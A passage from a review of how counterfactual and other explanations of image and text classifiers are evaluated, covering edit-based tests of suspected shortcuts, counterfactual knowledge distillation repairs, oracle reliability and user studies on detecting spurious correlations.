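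The second test edits the sentences that contain the pattern. One language model (GPT-4o) rewrites them to remove it, the code checks that it is gone, and another language model (Qwen3-32B) checks that the meaning relevant to the label is the same. If an edit fails, the first model tries again with feedback. For each accepted pair they compute

$$\Delta p = p(y \mid x') - p(y \mid x)$$

where y is the label linked to the pattern, x the original text and x' the edited one. If the average is clearly below zero, they conclude that the classifier uses the pattern.

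Changing a named feature and measuring the response confirmed nine of ten patterns for the language model BERT and six for another, RoBERTa. RoBERTa didn't respond to the patterns linked to contradiction that BERT used. Dataset statistics couldn't have revealed this difference, because both models were trained on the same data. For sentiment classifiers, none of the patterns passed the test, which is some evidence that it doesn't confirm every correlation it is given.

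Ravuru and Srivastava's way of counting has a weakness, however. If a sentence contains several suspected patterns, the first language model removes them together by default, and each pattern gets credit if its own code confirms that it is gone, even though the drop in probability might come from only one of them. Only a stricter version, which they used for some of their data on toxic comments, changes a single named feature, because it removes one pattern and keeps the others.

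The same approach works for language models that write free text. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI investigator look for unexpected behaviour, edit the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, and measure how often the behaviour occurred after each edit. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30.

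Karvonen and colleagues used these measurements to build a set of claims about what would change a model's behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the behaviour became at least 50 percentage points more or less common after the edit, and as false if the difference was 15 points or less. The gap between these thresholds is sensible because, with 30 responses before an edit and 30 after, the standard error of the difference can be as large as 13 points, so a single cut-off at 30 would mislabel many borderline claims. The investigator also wrote an explanation of each behaviour, but the researchers based the labels only on the measured effects because many of the explanations were probably incomplete or partly wrong.

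They then gave another AI system a transcript and a claim, and asked it to estimate the probability that the claim was true. None of three tools that read a model's internal activity improved the estimates. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, but rarely the link between them. One tool's output explicitly stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the claims where editing the feature changed the behaviour.

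Karvonen and colleagues concede that predicting these outcomes isn't useful in itself, because anyone with access to the model can make the edit and see the result. This gives advocates of named changes a strong argument. If someone can state a suspicion precisely enough to edit the prompt, measuring the effect is more reliable than interpreting an explanation.

### Testing the editor

In images, a generative model has to make the edit, so the change rate is only as trustworthy as that model. Xing and colleagues use three checks that don't need a correct answer:

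- **Composition:** the editor should return the same image when asked to change nothing.
- **Reversibility:** changing the view and then changing it back should restore the original.
- **Effectiveness:** the requested attribute should change and the others should stay the same, according to oracle models.

An editor that never changes anything would pass the first two checks perfectly, so the third is essential, and it depends on the oracles.

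The view oracle is nearly perfect, and according to its classifications, RadCF produced the requested view in over 99% of cases. It's less clear that nothing else changed. The effusion oracles' output matched the patient's original diagnosis in only 72.6% of cases after a change of view, compared with 80.7% after a change of sex and 82.7% after a change of age. These oracles are only moderately accurate (AUC 0.81 for AP and 0.86 for PA images), so it is hard to tell how many of the mismatches are oracle errors. If the editor adds or removes fluid when it changes the view, a good effusion classifier should change its decision, and the change rate would wrongly count this as use of the view.

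Such errors might explain part of the 11% at the lowest bias level, but they are a poor explanation for the rise to 47%, because Xing and colleagues used the same editor at all ten levels. The planted correlation is also the opposite of the one they consider plausible in hospitals, where patients with effusion are less mobile and so more likely to get an AP view. If RadCF had learned that link, switching an image from PA to AP would tend to add fluid. The biased classifiers associated AP with the *absence* of effusion, so the two effects would partly cancel out and lower the change rate.

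The choice of oracle can greatly change the apparent quality of an edit. When Xing and colleagues used RadCF to add or remove effusion, its success rate on the same images ranged from 32.0% to 47.2% across six outside classifiers, compared with 65.9% using their own oracles. The generators ranked in largely the same order across the six classifiers.

A generator can also learn to produce images that pass the oracles' tests. HVAE, which was compared with RadCF, received extra training that used classifiers to assess its images. It then changed effusion successfully in 99.1% of cases, according to the study's own oracles. But its images were the least realistic in the comparison, and the oracle recognised the patient's original sex in only 77.1% of them, compared with 96.8% for RadCF. Without the extra training, HVAE's success rate according to the six outside classifiers fell from 63–77% to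 26–44%.

Testing whether oracles can be trusted for this purpose requires true counterfactuals. Stanley, Vigneshwaran and colleagues built some in *Synthetic Ground Truth Counterfactuals for Comprehensive Evaluation of Causal Generative Models* (2025). They simulated brain scans of 2,002 people by deforming a template, making two versions of each person's scan that differ only by a small change of shape in one region. They then trained two generators, MACAW and a version of HVAE, to add this change to scans without it, and compared the results with the true counterfactuals.

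Let z be the true change, i.e. the difference between the two correct images, and z̃ the change that the generator made. Stanley and colleagues define two quantities:

$$E = \frac{\tilde{z} \cdot z}{\|z\|^2} \qquad A = \sqrt{\|\tilde{z}\|^2 - (E\|z\|)^2}$$

The effectiveness, E, measures how much of the intended change the generator made, and the amplification, A, measures how much else it changed. A perfect edit has E = 1 and A = 0. In a two-pixel image, for example, the intended change might be (2, 0) and the generated change (1.8, 0.6). Then E is 3.6/4 = 0.9, because the generator made 90% of the intended change, and A is 0.6, because it also altered the second pixel, which it should have left alone.

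HVAE was clearly better by these measures. Most of its edits had an effectiveness close to 1, while MACAW's varied more and came with more unintended changes, in one example throughout the brain. Evaluation with an oracle model favored MACAW instead. The oracle detected the intended change in 98.0% of MACAW's images but only 83.9% of HVAE's, and it missed the change in some HVAE images whose effectiveness was almost perfect. It classified all of the true counterfactuals correctly but failed on generated images, which are the only kind an editor produces.

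This comparison covers only two generators on simulated scans with one local change, so it doesn't show how often oracles get the ranking wrong. It does show that an oracle that does well on ordinary images can still rank generators wrongly. For real images, Stanley and colleagues suggest approximate answers, such as scans of "travelling subjects", people scanned on several machines. These could show whether an editor meant to change only the scanner does so correctly, but there is no equivalent for adding a disease.

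### The assumption about hidden causes

Even if the editor passes all of these tests, Xing and colleagues' method still relies on causal sufficiency, the assumption that no unobserved factor influences both a named variable, such as the view, and the rest of the image. They say real data probably violate this assumption.

To see where the assumption enters, consider how RadCF changes the view. Let v stand for the recorded facts about an image (view, sex, age and effusion) and g for the generator:

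$$u = g^{-1}(x, v), \qquad x' = g(u, v')$$

The first step turns the image x into a code u that should contain everything about the image, including the shape of this patient's ribs, except the recorded facts. The second step combines u with the new facts v', which differ only in the view, to produce the image x'. If the assumption holds and the generator has learned well, u contains no information about the view, and x' shows the same patient from the other view.

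Suppose that very ill patients more often get an AP view and also more often have tubes and other devices in their images. Severity of illness isn't recorded, and NIH-14 doesn't record devices either. The generator can then learn to add devices whenever it switches an image to AP. If the classifier responds to the devices, anyone reading the change rate will wrongly attribute that response to the view. Nobody can rule this out from images and labels alone.

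Xing and colleagues tested one consequence of the assumption on a version of RadCF. They trained simple classifiers to predict the recorded facts from the code u. The AUC was 0.57 for effusion, only slightly better than chance, but 0.76 for sex and 0.97 for the view. The code therefore contained clear information about the view, even though it was supposed to describe everything else. This doesn't prove that the view edits are wrong, since the generator did produce the requested view in almost all cases. But an auditor should be careful about describing the result as the same patient with only the view changed.

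Xing and colleagues defend edited images as useful even if they aren't the true counterfactuals. Their evidence supports this for comparing classifiers, because they created the bias themselves and the change rate followed it. It's harder to defend a claim about a single classifier, such as "20% of its decisions depend on the view", because there is no way to tell how much of the 20% comes from other things that changed along with the view.

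### Someone has to suspect the feature

The main limitation of this approach is that someone has to suspect a feature before testing it. Switching the view can't reveal that a classifier relies on a hospital's text marker, and a low change rate for the view might give the auditor false confidence in such a classifier.

Before an image editor can change a suspected feature, it has to learn what the feature looks like, usually from labelled examples, and the labels may be poor. When Xing and colleagues wanted to edit medical devices in a Brazilian collection of X-rays, they found so many errors in the device labels that they discarded about a quarter of the frontal images. Even then, the oracle classified only 72.9% of the device edits as successful. If that figure is right, a classifier that relied entirely on devices would probably show a change rate of only about 73%. Weng and colleagues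 designed FastDiME for features that occupy a small part of the image, so a difference in staining that affects a whole tissue slide would require a different editor.

For text, *UNMASK* relaxes the requirement to suspect a pattern in advance, because a language model can easily generate hundreds of patterns to test. But the method can only test patterns that the language model generates and can write as code.

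## The case for judging explanations by the repairs they make possible

People can't edit a feature they don't suspect, but they can act on what an explainer shows them and check whether the classifier improves. On this view, if acting on explanations removes a shortcut, the explanations must have contained correct information about the classifier, regardless of what the reference answer would have been. Bender and colleagues add that this test ranks useful explanations above those that people merely expect. Surveys can't do this, as the question about zebra stripes showed.

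### How the repair works

Most of the evidence comes from Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), the method that Bender and colleagues introduced in their 2023 paper on follicles. It needs a trained classifier, a counterfactual explainer, a set of images and a teacher. One round works like this:

1. The explainer generates a counterfactual for each image.
2. The teacher compares the two pictures and decides whether the real class has changed.
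3. If it hasn't (a "false" counterfactual), the changed picture joins the training data under its original label.
4. The classifier trains again on the enlarged data, and the next round explains the new classifier.

Suppose a smile classifier has 800 training images: 392 of smiling people with a dark tag, 392 of serious people with a faint tag, and 8 of each of the other two combinations. For a serious person with a faint tag, the explainer darkens the tag and the classifier switches to "smiling". The teacher sees that the person is still serious, so the edited picture becomes a new training example of a serious person with a dark tag. If one such edit worked for each of the 784 typical images, the two rare groups would grow from 8 to 400 images each, and the tag would be almost useless for predicting the label.

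An explainer that both darkened the tag and added a smile would not achieve this. The teacher would decide the class had changed, and Delzer and Bender discard such pictures because they usually belong to groups that are already large. (The 2023 version of CFKD added them under the new label, which here would have produced even more smiling people with dark tags.) The explanation most likely to fool a person therefore leaves the shortcut in place and shows up as a failed repair. This is an advantage over scores such as agreement with an untagged oracle, which improve when the smile is added.

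A counterfactual that changes more than the minimum may be more useful for a repair. In 2023, Bender and colleagues continued each search for a counterfactual until the classifier was 80% confident in the new class, because training on pictures at the decision boundary would hardly move that boundary.

### Measuring the repair

Someone repairing a classifier needs to know when to stop, and accuracy on validation images is a poor guide if these contain the same shortcut. Bender and colleagues proposed *feedback accuracy* instead, the share of counterfactuals for validation images that the teacher accepts as real changes of class:

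$$\text{feedback accuracy} = \frac{N_{\text{accepted}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

They tested it on a hair-colour classifier whose training images were brighter or darker depending on the label. During the repair, feedback accuracy and accuracy on test images where brightness did not depend on the label both rose, while validation accuracy fell.

Feedback accuracy also depends on the explainer. If the explainer changed both the tag and the mouth in every picture, the teacher would accept every picture, and a classifier that relied entirely on the tag would score 100%. The measure is reasonable for tracking one classifier through a repair with a fixed explainer, but not for comparing the accuracy of different explainers.

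To compare explainers, Bender and colleagues use the *gain*, the share of a classifier's errors that the repair removes:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy after} - \text{accuracy before}}{\text{error before}}$$

They measure accuracy on test images in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. For example, if a classifier is right on 60% of these images before the repair and on 90% after it, the gain is (90 − 60)/(100 − 60) = 75%. If accuracy instead falls to 58%, the gain is −5%.

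Bender and colleagues measured the gain for four explainers in their paper on explainer design. In a later paper on repairing classifiers, Bender and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,000 images per dataset and a correlation of 0.96 between the shortcut and the label. They reported accuracies, from which one can calculate the gains. All figures are in percent, for ResNet-18 classifiers:

| Explainer | Square: first paper | Square: later paper | Tagged faces: first paper | Tagged faces: later paper | Camelyon17: first paper | Camelyon17: later paper |
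| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACE | 0.0 | 0 | 37.8 | 58 | 7.0 | 0 |
| DiME | 9.3 | 0 | 3.0 | 22 | −3.8 | −15 |
| FastDiME | −3.3 | 76 | 8.25 | 19 | 16.3 | −10 |
| SCE | 93.4 | 89 | 69.6 | 58 | 22.0 | 52 |

SCE has the highest gain in every column, although on the tagged faces in the later paper it leads ACE by only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. The other explainers' results are much less stable. FastDiME went from slightly harming the Square classifier to removing three quarters of its errors, and from helping the Camelyon17 classifier to harming it. A gain therefore measures how well an explainer did in one experiment, so a single low gain isn't good evidence that its explanations are wrong.

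The dominant rate is meant to measure whether explanations show what a classifier mainly relies on. If gain measured this too, the two should agree, but in the first paper their rank correlation is 0.4 on Square, 0 on the tagged faces and 1 on Camelyon17. Gain agrees more consistently with the share of attempts that produce a flip that also works on an imitation of the classifier, with a rank correlation of 0.8 on all three datasets. Four explainers are too few to conclude much, but gain may depend largely on how many usable training pictures an explainer supplies.

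### CFKD compared with other repairs

In an April 2026 study, Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with four other ways of repairing a classifier. They wanted conditions like those in medicine, where data are scarce and a shortcut can be very strong. Four of the five datasets had 800 training and 200 validation images each. In the "symmetric" version of each, the shortcut agreed with the label in 98% of the images, leaving 8 training and 2 validation images in each of the two rare groups. In the "asymmetric" version, the shortcut was common in one class and rare in the other, so there was only one rare group. The fifth dataset was the 1,507 follicle images, in which size and class are naturally correlated.

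The four competitors need to know which images contain the shortcut, and in the main comparison they had this information:

- **Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR)** retrains only the last layer of the network, using equal numbers of images from each combination of class and shortcut.
- **Group-DRO** is the training method from the chest X-ray experiments with the dots.
- **P-ClArC** finds the direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the shortcut and removes it.
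- **RR-ClArC** finds the same direction and penalises the network for responding to it.

Delzer and Bender calculated accuracy separately for the four combinations of class and shortcut and took the average, so that the common combinations wouldn't hide failures on the rare ones:

| Dataset | Before | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group-DRO | DFR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Square, symmetric | 51.1 | **94.5** | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
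| Square, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | **92.4** | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Tagged faces, symmetric | 51.3 | **79.6** | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Tagged faces, asymmetric | 59.4 | **86.6** | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond hair, symmetric | 72.7 | **79.1** | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond hair, asymmetric | 76.2 | **87.2** | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | **81.3** | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
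| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | **81.8** |
| Follicles | 72.5 | **83.9** | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |

CFKD came first on six datasets and second on two. On some datasets its lead was large, but on the follicle dataset it was only 1.2 points ahead of DFR. There were about 150 follicle test images, so one or two images in a small group could account for that difference.

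Two validation images per rare group are too few to choose between repaired classifiers. A single image changes its group's accuracy by 50 percentage points and the average over the four groups by 12.5. A repaired classifier that is right on only half of the images in each of two rare groups has a 1 in 16 chance of classifying all four validation images correctly. Among 20 such classifiers with independent errors, there is about a 72% chance that at least one does so and looks like a success.

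Delzer and Bender saw the effects of this on the follicles. The version of P-ClArC that did best on the validation images reached 76.6% on the test images, while another version, which differed only in how it calculated the shortcut's direction, reached 81.1%. The problem was worst for methods with many settings to try. CFKD avoids it because it chooses the classifier by feedback accuracy, which needs no real images from the rare groups.

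It also requires no labels for the shortcut. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain these labels with SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps of the regions that influenced each decision. This produced usable labels for only five of the nine datasets, even after a lot of manual work. With those labels, RR-ClArC left the follicle classifier at 68.8%, worse than before the repair.

But the main comparison wasn't entirely fair to the competitors. DFR's developers recommend retraining on images that the network hasn't seen, but Delzer and Bender refused to provide any because they considered extra data an unfair advantage. On most datasets, DFR had to reuse 32 training images, which the network had usually learned almost perfectly. CFKD, by contrast, had an oracle model trained on data without the shortcut. The oracle judged four counterfactuals for each training and validation image, or up to 4,000 image-counterfactual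 pairs on most datasets. At ten seconds per pair, a human expert would need about 11 hours to judge 4,000.

The results also come from a small group of researchers. Sidney Bender helped develop CFKD, SCE and the gain, and is one of this comparison's two authors. CFKD's accuracies on the symmetric datasets and the follicles match those in the earlier paper by Bender, Delzer and colleagues to the first decimal. The figures probably come from the same runs, so the comparison shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

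CFKD failed on the asymmetric Camelyon17 dataset. Delzer and Bender found the counterfactuals plausible. Some changed the cell structure and others mainly changed the colour. They couldn't work out why CFKD had failed, because nobody knows what an ideal counterfactual of a tissue image should look like or what its real class would be. Judging explanations by repairs therefore avoids the need for a correct answer only when the repair succeeds. After a failure, the fault could lie with the explanations, the teacher or the retraining.

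### Why a gain might not vindicate the explanations

In most of these experiments, the teacher already has the knowledge that the classifier lacks. For example, an oracle trained on faces whose tags are unrelated to smiling has learned to ignore the tag. In 2023, Bender and colleagues themselves called the oracle unsuitable for real applications, since anyone who had such data should train the classifier on them instead. Using an oracle makes the experiments easy to run and repeat, but they then measure only how much explanations help when the teacher is almost always right.

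Measuring the gain also requires test images without the shortcut, which are hard to assemble before the shortcut is known. Bender and colleagues had no such images when they first repaired the follicle classifier, so they could report only that its counterfactuals had started to remove granulosa cells instead of shrinking the follicle. Researchers could measure the later figure of 83.9% because they had identified size as the shortcut and sorted the images by it. But anyone with images sorted this way can detect the shortcut without any explanation, by comparing the classifier's accuracy on large and small follicles.

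The objection that bears most directly on correctness is that retraining might help even when most of the explanations mislead. Bender and colleagues ran two controls that address part of it. On a version of Square with a weaker correlation, they replaced the teacher with one that answered at random, and the classifier fell to chance. They also added pictures that the same diffusion model had varied without guidance from the classifier:

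| Dataset (symmetric) | Before | With unguided pictures | With CFKD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Square | 51.1 | 54.9 | 94.5 |
| Tagged faces | 51.3 | 63.1 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair | 72.7 | 72.7 | 79.1 |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3 | 55.3 | 78.7 |

Adding generated pictures alone therefore explains little of the improvement, except perhaps on the tagged faces, where it produced about 40% of the gain. The random teacher's results show that correct labels matter, but that would be true of any training data. A stricter control would give the same teacher an equal number of counterfactuals made for a *different* classifier. If these repaired the original classifier just as well, the improvement would not depend on explaining that classifier's own decisions.

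Some evidence suggests that a set of explanations can produce a large gain even when most of them miss the main feature. Without the parts that keep its changes small, SCE had a dominant rate of only 25.8% on Square, but Bender and colleagues still measured a gain of 68.7%. Someone looking at these counterfactuals one at a time would usually have missed the importance of the background. Retraining used all of them together, and the minority that changed the background were apparently enough to produce the gain. A gain can therefore show that a set of explanations contained useful information, but not that any particular explanation was right.

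The improvement also doesn't have to come from removing the suspected shortcut. In the later paper, Bender and colleagues found that CFKD also improved classifiers trained on data with no planted correlation. They attribute this to other, unknown shortcuts, which is possible. But the classifier and the teacher disagree on every false counterfactual, so training on these pictures can correct ordinary mistakes too.

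### A teacher who doesn't know the shortcut

Defenders of the approach can reply that the oracle only stands in for a human expert, who can recognise the real class without knowing the shortcut. A pathologist who has never thought about follicle size can still count the layers of granulosa cells and see that an enlarged follicle remains primordial. Bender and colleagues consider this easier than finding a shortcut in heatmaps, because the expert only has to decide whether the class has changed.

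There is a good reply to the objection that the teacher must know the answer. The teacher supplies ground truth about the data, which people often have, and the explainer supplies candidates for what the model uses. However, *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) goes too far when it concludes that the classifier must rely on a spurious correlation whenever the teacher's label stays the same, because the label also stays the same if the explainer has only added faint, scattered pixels.

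There is less evidence about human teachers than about oracles. In the 2023 experiment on hair colour, a human teacher and the oracle produced similar results. On Square, a human teacher also improved the classifier, though less than the oracle did. But almost anyone can judge hair colour or the brightness of a square. Judging follicles requires expertise, and for that task the researchers acted as the teacher themselves. They judged 100 counterfactuals in each of three rounds, already knowing about the size shortcut. They also used an oracle to repair a classifier for colorectal cancer tissue, but left open whether its new strategy made medical sense. The reply would be much stronger if pathologists who hadn't heard of the shortcut judged the counterfactuals and the classifier then improved on images sorted by follicle size.

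Another obstacle is the expert's time, and *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* tries to reduce how much is needed. Its method divides the internal representation of a foundation model (a large network that can be reused for many tasks) into thousands of directions, each of which ideally stands for one visual feature. It ranks the directions by how often changing each one flips the classifier's decision. The expert then decides whether each direction is a shortcut, which takes one decision per direction instead of one per picture.

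The researchers applied this to a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars in ordinary photographs with no planted shortcut. One highly ranked direction was graffiti, which other researchers had already reported as a spurious feature for freight cars. Another appeared to be a view straight down a railway track. After a round of CFKD on the track direction, average accuracy over the combinations of car type and track rose from 96.4% to 97.2%, a reported gain of 21.6%.

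The improvement is only 0.8 percentage points, and the example comes from the group that developed CFKD. Still, it suggests a way to measure a gain without knowing the shortcut beforehand. People sort test images by a feature that the explanation points to. This measures the gain only for the shortcut that the explainer found.

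## The case against trusting explanations to find unknown shortcuts

In the freight-car example, someone had to look at the pictures and realise that graffiti was a shortcut. Sceptics doubt that people can do this reliably without knowing in advance what to look for. In their view, tests with planted shortcuts make explanations look more useful than they are, because the tester already knows the answer. Kumar and colleagues, for instance, could train a network to detect their black dot because they had put it there. An auditor with an unfamiliar classifier may see several small changes in each counterfactual and have to guess which matter.

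### Heatmaps of a hidden tag

The most direct evidence for this position comes from Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They describe an engineer who receives a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the images, and they ask whether explanations would help her find out.

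They used hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays sorted by the severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. To create a shortcut, they added a signal to the training images of one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blur in the background. They then checked that the trained network used the signal. They took images that lacked it and that the network didn't assign to the class in question, added the signal, and measured how often the network switched to that class:

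$$\text{spurious score} = P\left[f(x^{s}) = j \;\middle|\; f(x) \neq j\right]$$

Here f is the network's decision, x the original image, x^s the image with the signal, and j the class linked to the signal. Networks that scored above 0.85 counted as relying on the shortcut, and those that scored below 0.1 for every signal and class counted as normal. The score works like a change rate for a named feature and largely avoids the blame problem.

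Adebayo and colleagues tested three kinds of explanation, none of them counterfactual. The first was heatmaps, which they made with four methods. The second was TCAV, which measures how strongly a class's score responds to a concept, such as "wrist" or "hospital tag", that the user defines with example images. The third was influence functions, which rank the training images by how much they affected the network's performance on a given image.

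For the heatmaps, they used three measures, each of which compares two heatmaps by structural similarity (1 means identical). The ranges below cover the four heatmap methods on the hand X-rays:

| Measure | Heatmaps compared | Good result | Tag | Blur |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known-signal detection | The shortcut network's, for an image with the signal, and an ideal one that highlights only the signal | High | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
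| False alarms | The normal and the shortcut network's, for an image with the signal | Low | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |
| Unknown-signal detection | The normal and the shortcut network's, for an image without the signal | Low | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |

The group treats values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. So the heatmaps located the tag fairly well but mostly missed the blur, even though the testers knew where it was.

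The false alarms are perhaps more worrying. On the dog photographs, the simplest gradient method's similarity to the ideal heatmap was 0.71 for networks that used the tag and 0.76 for networks that ignored it. An auditor who saw the tag highlighted could not have told whether the network used it. *Feature salience* (2026), which includes experiments with watermarks and lightness, also concludes that explanations depend more on how salient a feature is than on how useful it is for the task.

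The measure for unknown signals is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps fail to reveal an unknown tag, but for three of the four methods, the similarity between the two networks' heatmaps was only 0.35 to 0.39, so they did differ. Still, the engineer has no normal network to compare hers with, and the heatmaps of two normal networks might differ just as much. A simpler argument for their conclusion is that a heatmap can't highlight a tag in an image that doesn't have one.

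TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, but not the blur. It also seemed less prone to false alarms. But its scores for ordinary concepts, such as parts of the hand, did not differ significantly between normal and shortcut networks, so someone who never thought of testing tags would get no warning. Adebayo and colleagues also tried to find candidate concepts by automatically cutting images into segments, but this worked for the tag in only 25% of the examples.

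Influence functions ranked tagged training images higher, but the user could notice this only by starting from a tagged image. One common score for such rankings is the share of top-ranked images from the same class as the image being explained. This score went up for the shortcut networks, which would have made them look more trustworthy.

### Would people recommend the model?

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people. They randomly divided the participants into two groups and told only one of them about possible spurious signals. Participants looked at a dog-breed classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and rated how likely they were to recommend it, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings (SmoothGrad is one of the heatmap methods):

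| Explanation | Not warned: normal model | Not warned: shortcut model | Warned: normal model | Warned: shortcut model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No explanation led the unwarned participants to clearly reject the shortcut model. Among the warned participants, only those given TCAV explanations rejected it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from all their experiments that explanations can confirm that a model relies on a visible signal if the user knows the signal in advance.

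The medians are a little more favourable to explanations than this suggests. Unwarned participants gave the shortcut model a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with any type of explanation, so the explanations did make people more doubtful. With TCAV, the warning lowered the median by one point for *both* models. The warning may have made people more suspicious in general without helping them tell the models apart, but medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to be sure.

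A recommendation is also an indirect measure of whether someone noticed the shortcut. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) report in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* that people in their pilot studies considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Adebayo and colleagues' results also may not hold for people like the engineer in the example, because only 51 of the 200 participants were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field.

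These results may not fully carry over to counterfactuals. One of the obstacles is smaller for them, because a counterfactual can add something that isn't in the image. If a network relies on a tag, an explainer could change the network's decision about an untagged X-ray by drawing a tag, provided that its generator has learned to draw tags. The engineer wouldn't need to start with a tagged image. But she would still have to notice the tag among the other changes and realise that it matters, and only experiments with people can show how often that happens.

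### Counterfactuals against a grid of examples

Sixt and colleagues ran such an experiment. They generated pictures of two abstract animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each built from eight blocks. The animals differ in whether one pair of legs points inwards or outwards. In some pictures the leg position was ambiguous. The animal's colour gave extra information about the class in these pictures, so using colour could help a network classify them. The shape of the blocks also correlated with leg position, but not in the ambiguous pictures. The background and the animal's posture were unrelated to the class.

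Sixt and colleagues changed one attribute at a time to measure which attributes their trained network used, then asked participants whether each attribute was relevant to the network. One group saw counterfactuals, in which the picture changed gradually as the network's output moved from one class to the other. A second group saw a grid of 50 example images sorted by the network's output, with no explanation. A third saw automatically discovered "concepts", shown as highlighted regions.

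The study recruited 240 people and analysed the answers of 192, after excluding those who had misunderstood the task or copied and pasted their answers. That left 62 people in the counterfactual group, 71 in the example group and 59 in the concept group.

| Attribute | Relevant to the network? | Decisions that flip when it changes | Correct answers with counterfactuals | Correct answers with example grid |
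| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leg position | Yes | 41.7% | 100% | 85.9% |
| Colour | Yes | 7.1% | 82.3% | 59.2% |
| Block shape | Yes | 3.9% | 90.3% | 93.0% |
| Background | No | 2.6% | 79.0% | 95.8% |
| Posture | No | 3.5–3.6% | 71.0% | 70.4% |
| All five | | | 84.5% | 80.8% |

The overall difference between counterfactuals and the grid was not statistically significant (P = 0.44). The concept group got 32.2% right, worse than guessing.

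The similar totals hide different kinds of error. Averaged over the three relevant attributes, the counterfactual group recognised 91% and the example group 79%. But the counterfactual group also wrongly called the two irrelevant attributes relevant in 25% of cases, compared with 17% for the example group. For an auditor this may be a good trade, since she can test a false suspicion by changing the named feature, whereas she won't test a shortcut she has missed. (Sixt and colleagues had not planned the comparisons of single attributes in advance, so these are less reliable than the overall result.)

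The written answers help to explain the errors. Many people expected every image to fit a rule. One participant in the example group reasoned that colour couldn't matter because there were blue animals of both kinds. But a shortcut is a statistical tendency, so exceptions don't rule it out.

The errors about the background had a different cause. The counterfactuals had changed the background slightly, by 0.045 on average when measured with a separate network, compared with 0.44 for colour and 0.66 for leg position. In the counterfactual group, 29 people saw no change in the background and 21 saw one. Of those 21, 12 concluded that the background was relevant and 9 that the change was too small to matter.

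This study is fairly strong evidence that counterfactuals aren't automatically better than looking at examples. But it didn't test whether people can discover an unknown shortcut, because the questions named all five attributes. Participants were therefore closer to Adebayo and colleagues' warned group than to the unwarned one. People who had to think of "background colour" themselves would probably do worse with either method.

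### Other studies with people

Several other user studies, with different kinds of data and explanation, show the same dependence on knowing what to look for. In *NoMatterXAI* (2024), people compared text classifiers whose measured gender bias ranged from 0.7% to 17.1%. Seeing changed texts that left the classifier's decision the same helped them rank the classifiers by bias, but the instructions had defined bias and told them to look for gender bias. *DEXTER* (2025) also named the bias in its question, which asked 100 crowd workers to rate how well each written report on an image classifier reflected the presence or absence of a gender bias.

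People who have to describe a bias themselves can notice it and still describe it incorrectly. *GLOBE-CE* (2023) tested this with 24 people who had a background in AI, showing them summaries of recourse, the changes people would have to make to get a better decision. One model was biased against women, but its recourse was biased against men. Of eight participants who used an older method called AReS, seven said the recourse was biased, but none described the bias correctly.

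People may also like explanations that don't help them. In *ACTER* (2024), participants tried to work out why a simulated car had crashed. They rated counterfactuals as more useful and detailed than the alternative, but non-experts didn't diagnose or correct the failures any better with them. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) studied explanations with varying amounts of additional information, such as histograms and profiles of similar candidates, and reports that the extra material led people to support highly discriminatory models without justification.

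*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) compared image explanations with no explanation, partly on photographs of huskies and wolves, a standard example of classifier bias. People given uninformative explanations predicted the classifier's decisions less well than people given none. Of these studies, only the experiment by Sixt and colleagues shows how well people find an image classifier's shortcut with counterfactuals, so the others support the sceptics only indirectly.

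### Signals too faint to recognise

The sceptical argument is strongest for signals spread thinly across the whole image. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites earlier research in which networks predicted patients' race from medical images, although human experts couldn't see any sign of it. A classifier could use such a signal as a shortcut.

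A rough calculation shows how this is possible. Suppose one scanner makes every pixel half a grey level brighter, on a scale from 0 to 255, and each pixel also has random noise with a standard deviation of 10. The shift is undetectable in a single pixel. But a 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, and if their noise is independent, the average over the image has a standard deviation of only 10/224, or about 0.045, and the shift is 11 times as large as that. A network that averages over the image could therefore identify the scanner almost perfectly, at least for images with similar content, while a person would see no difference.

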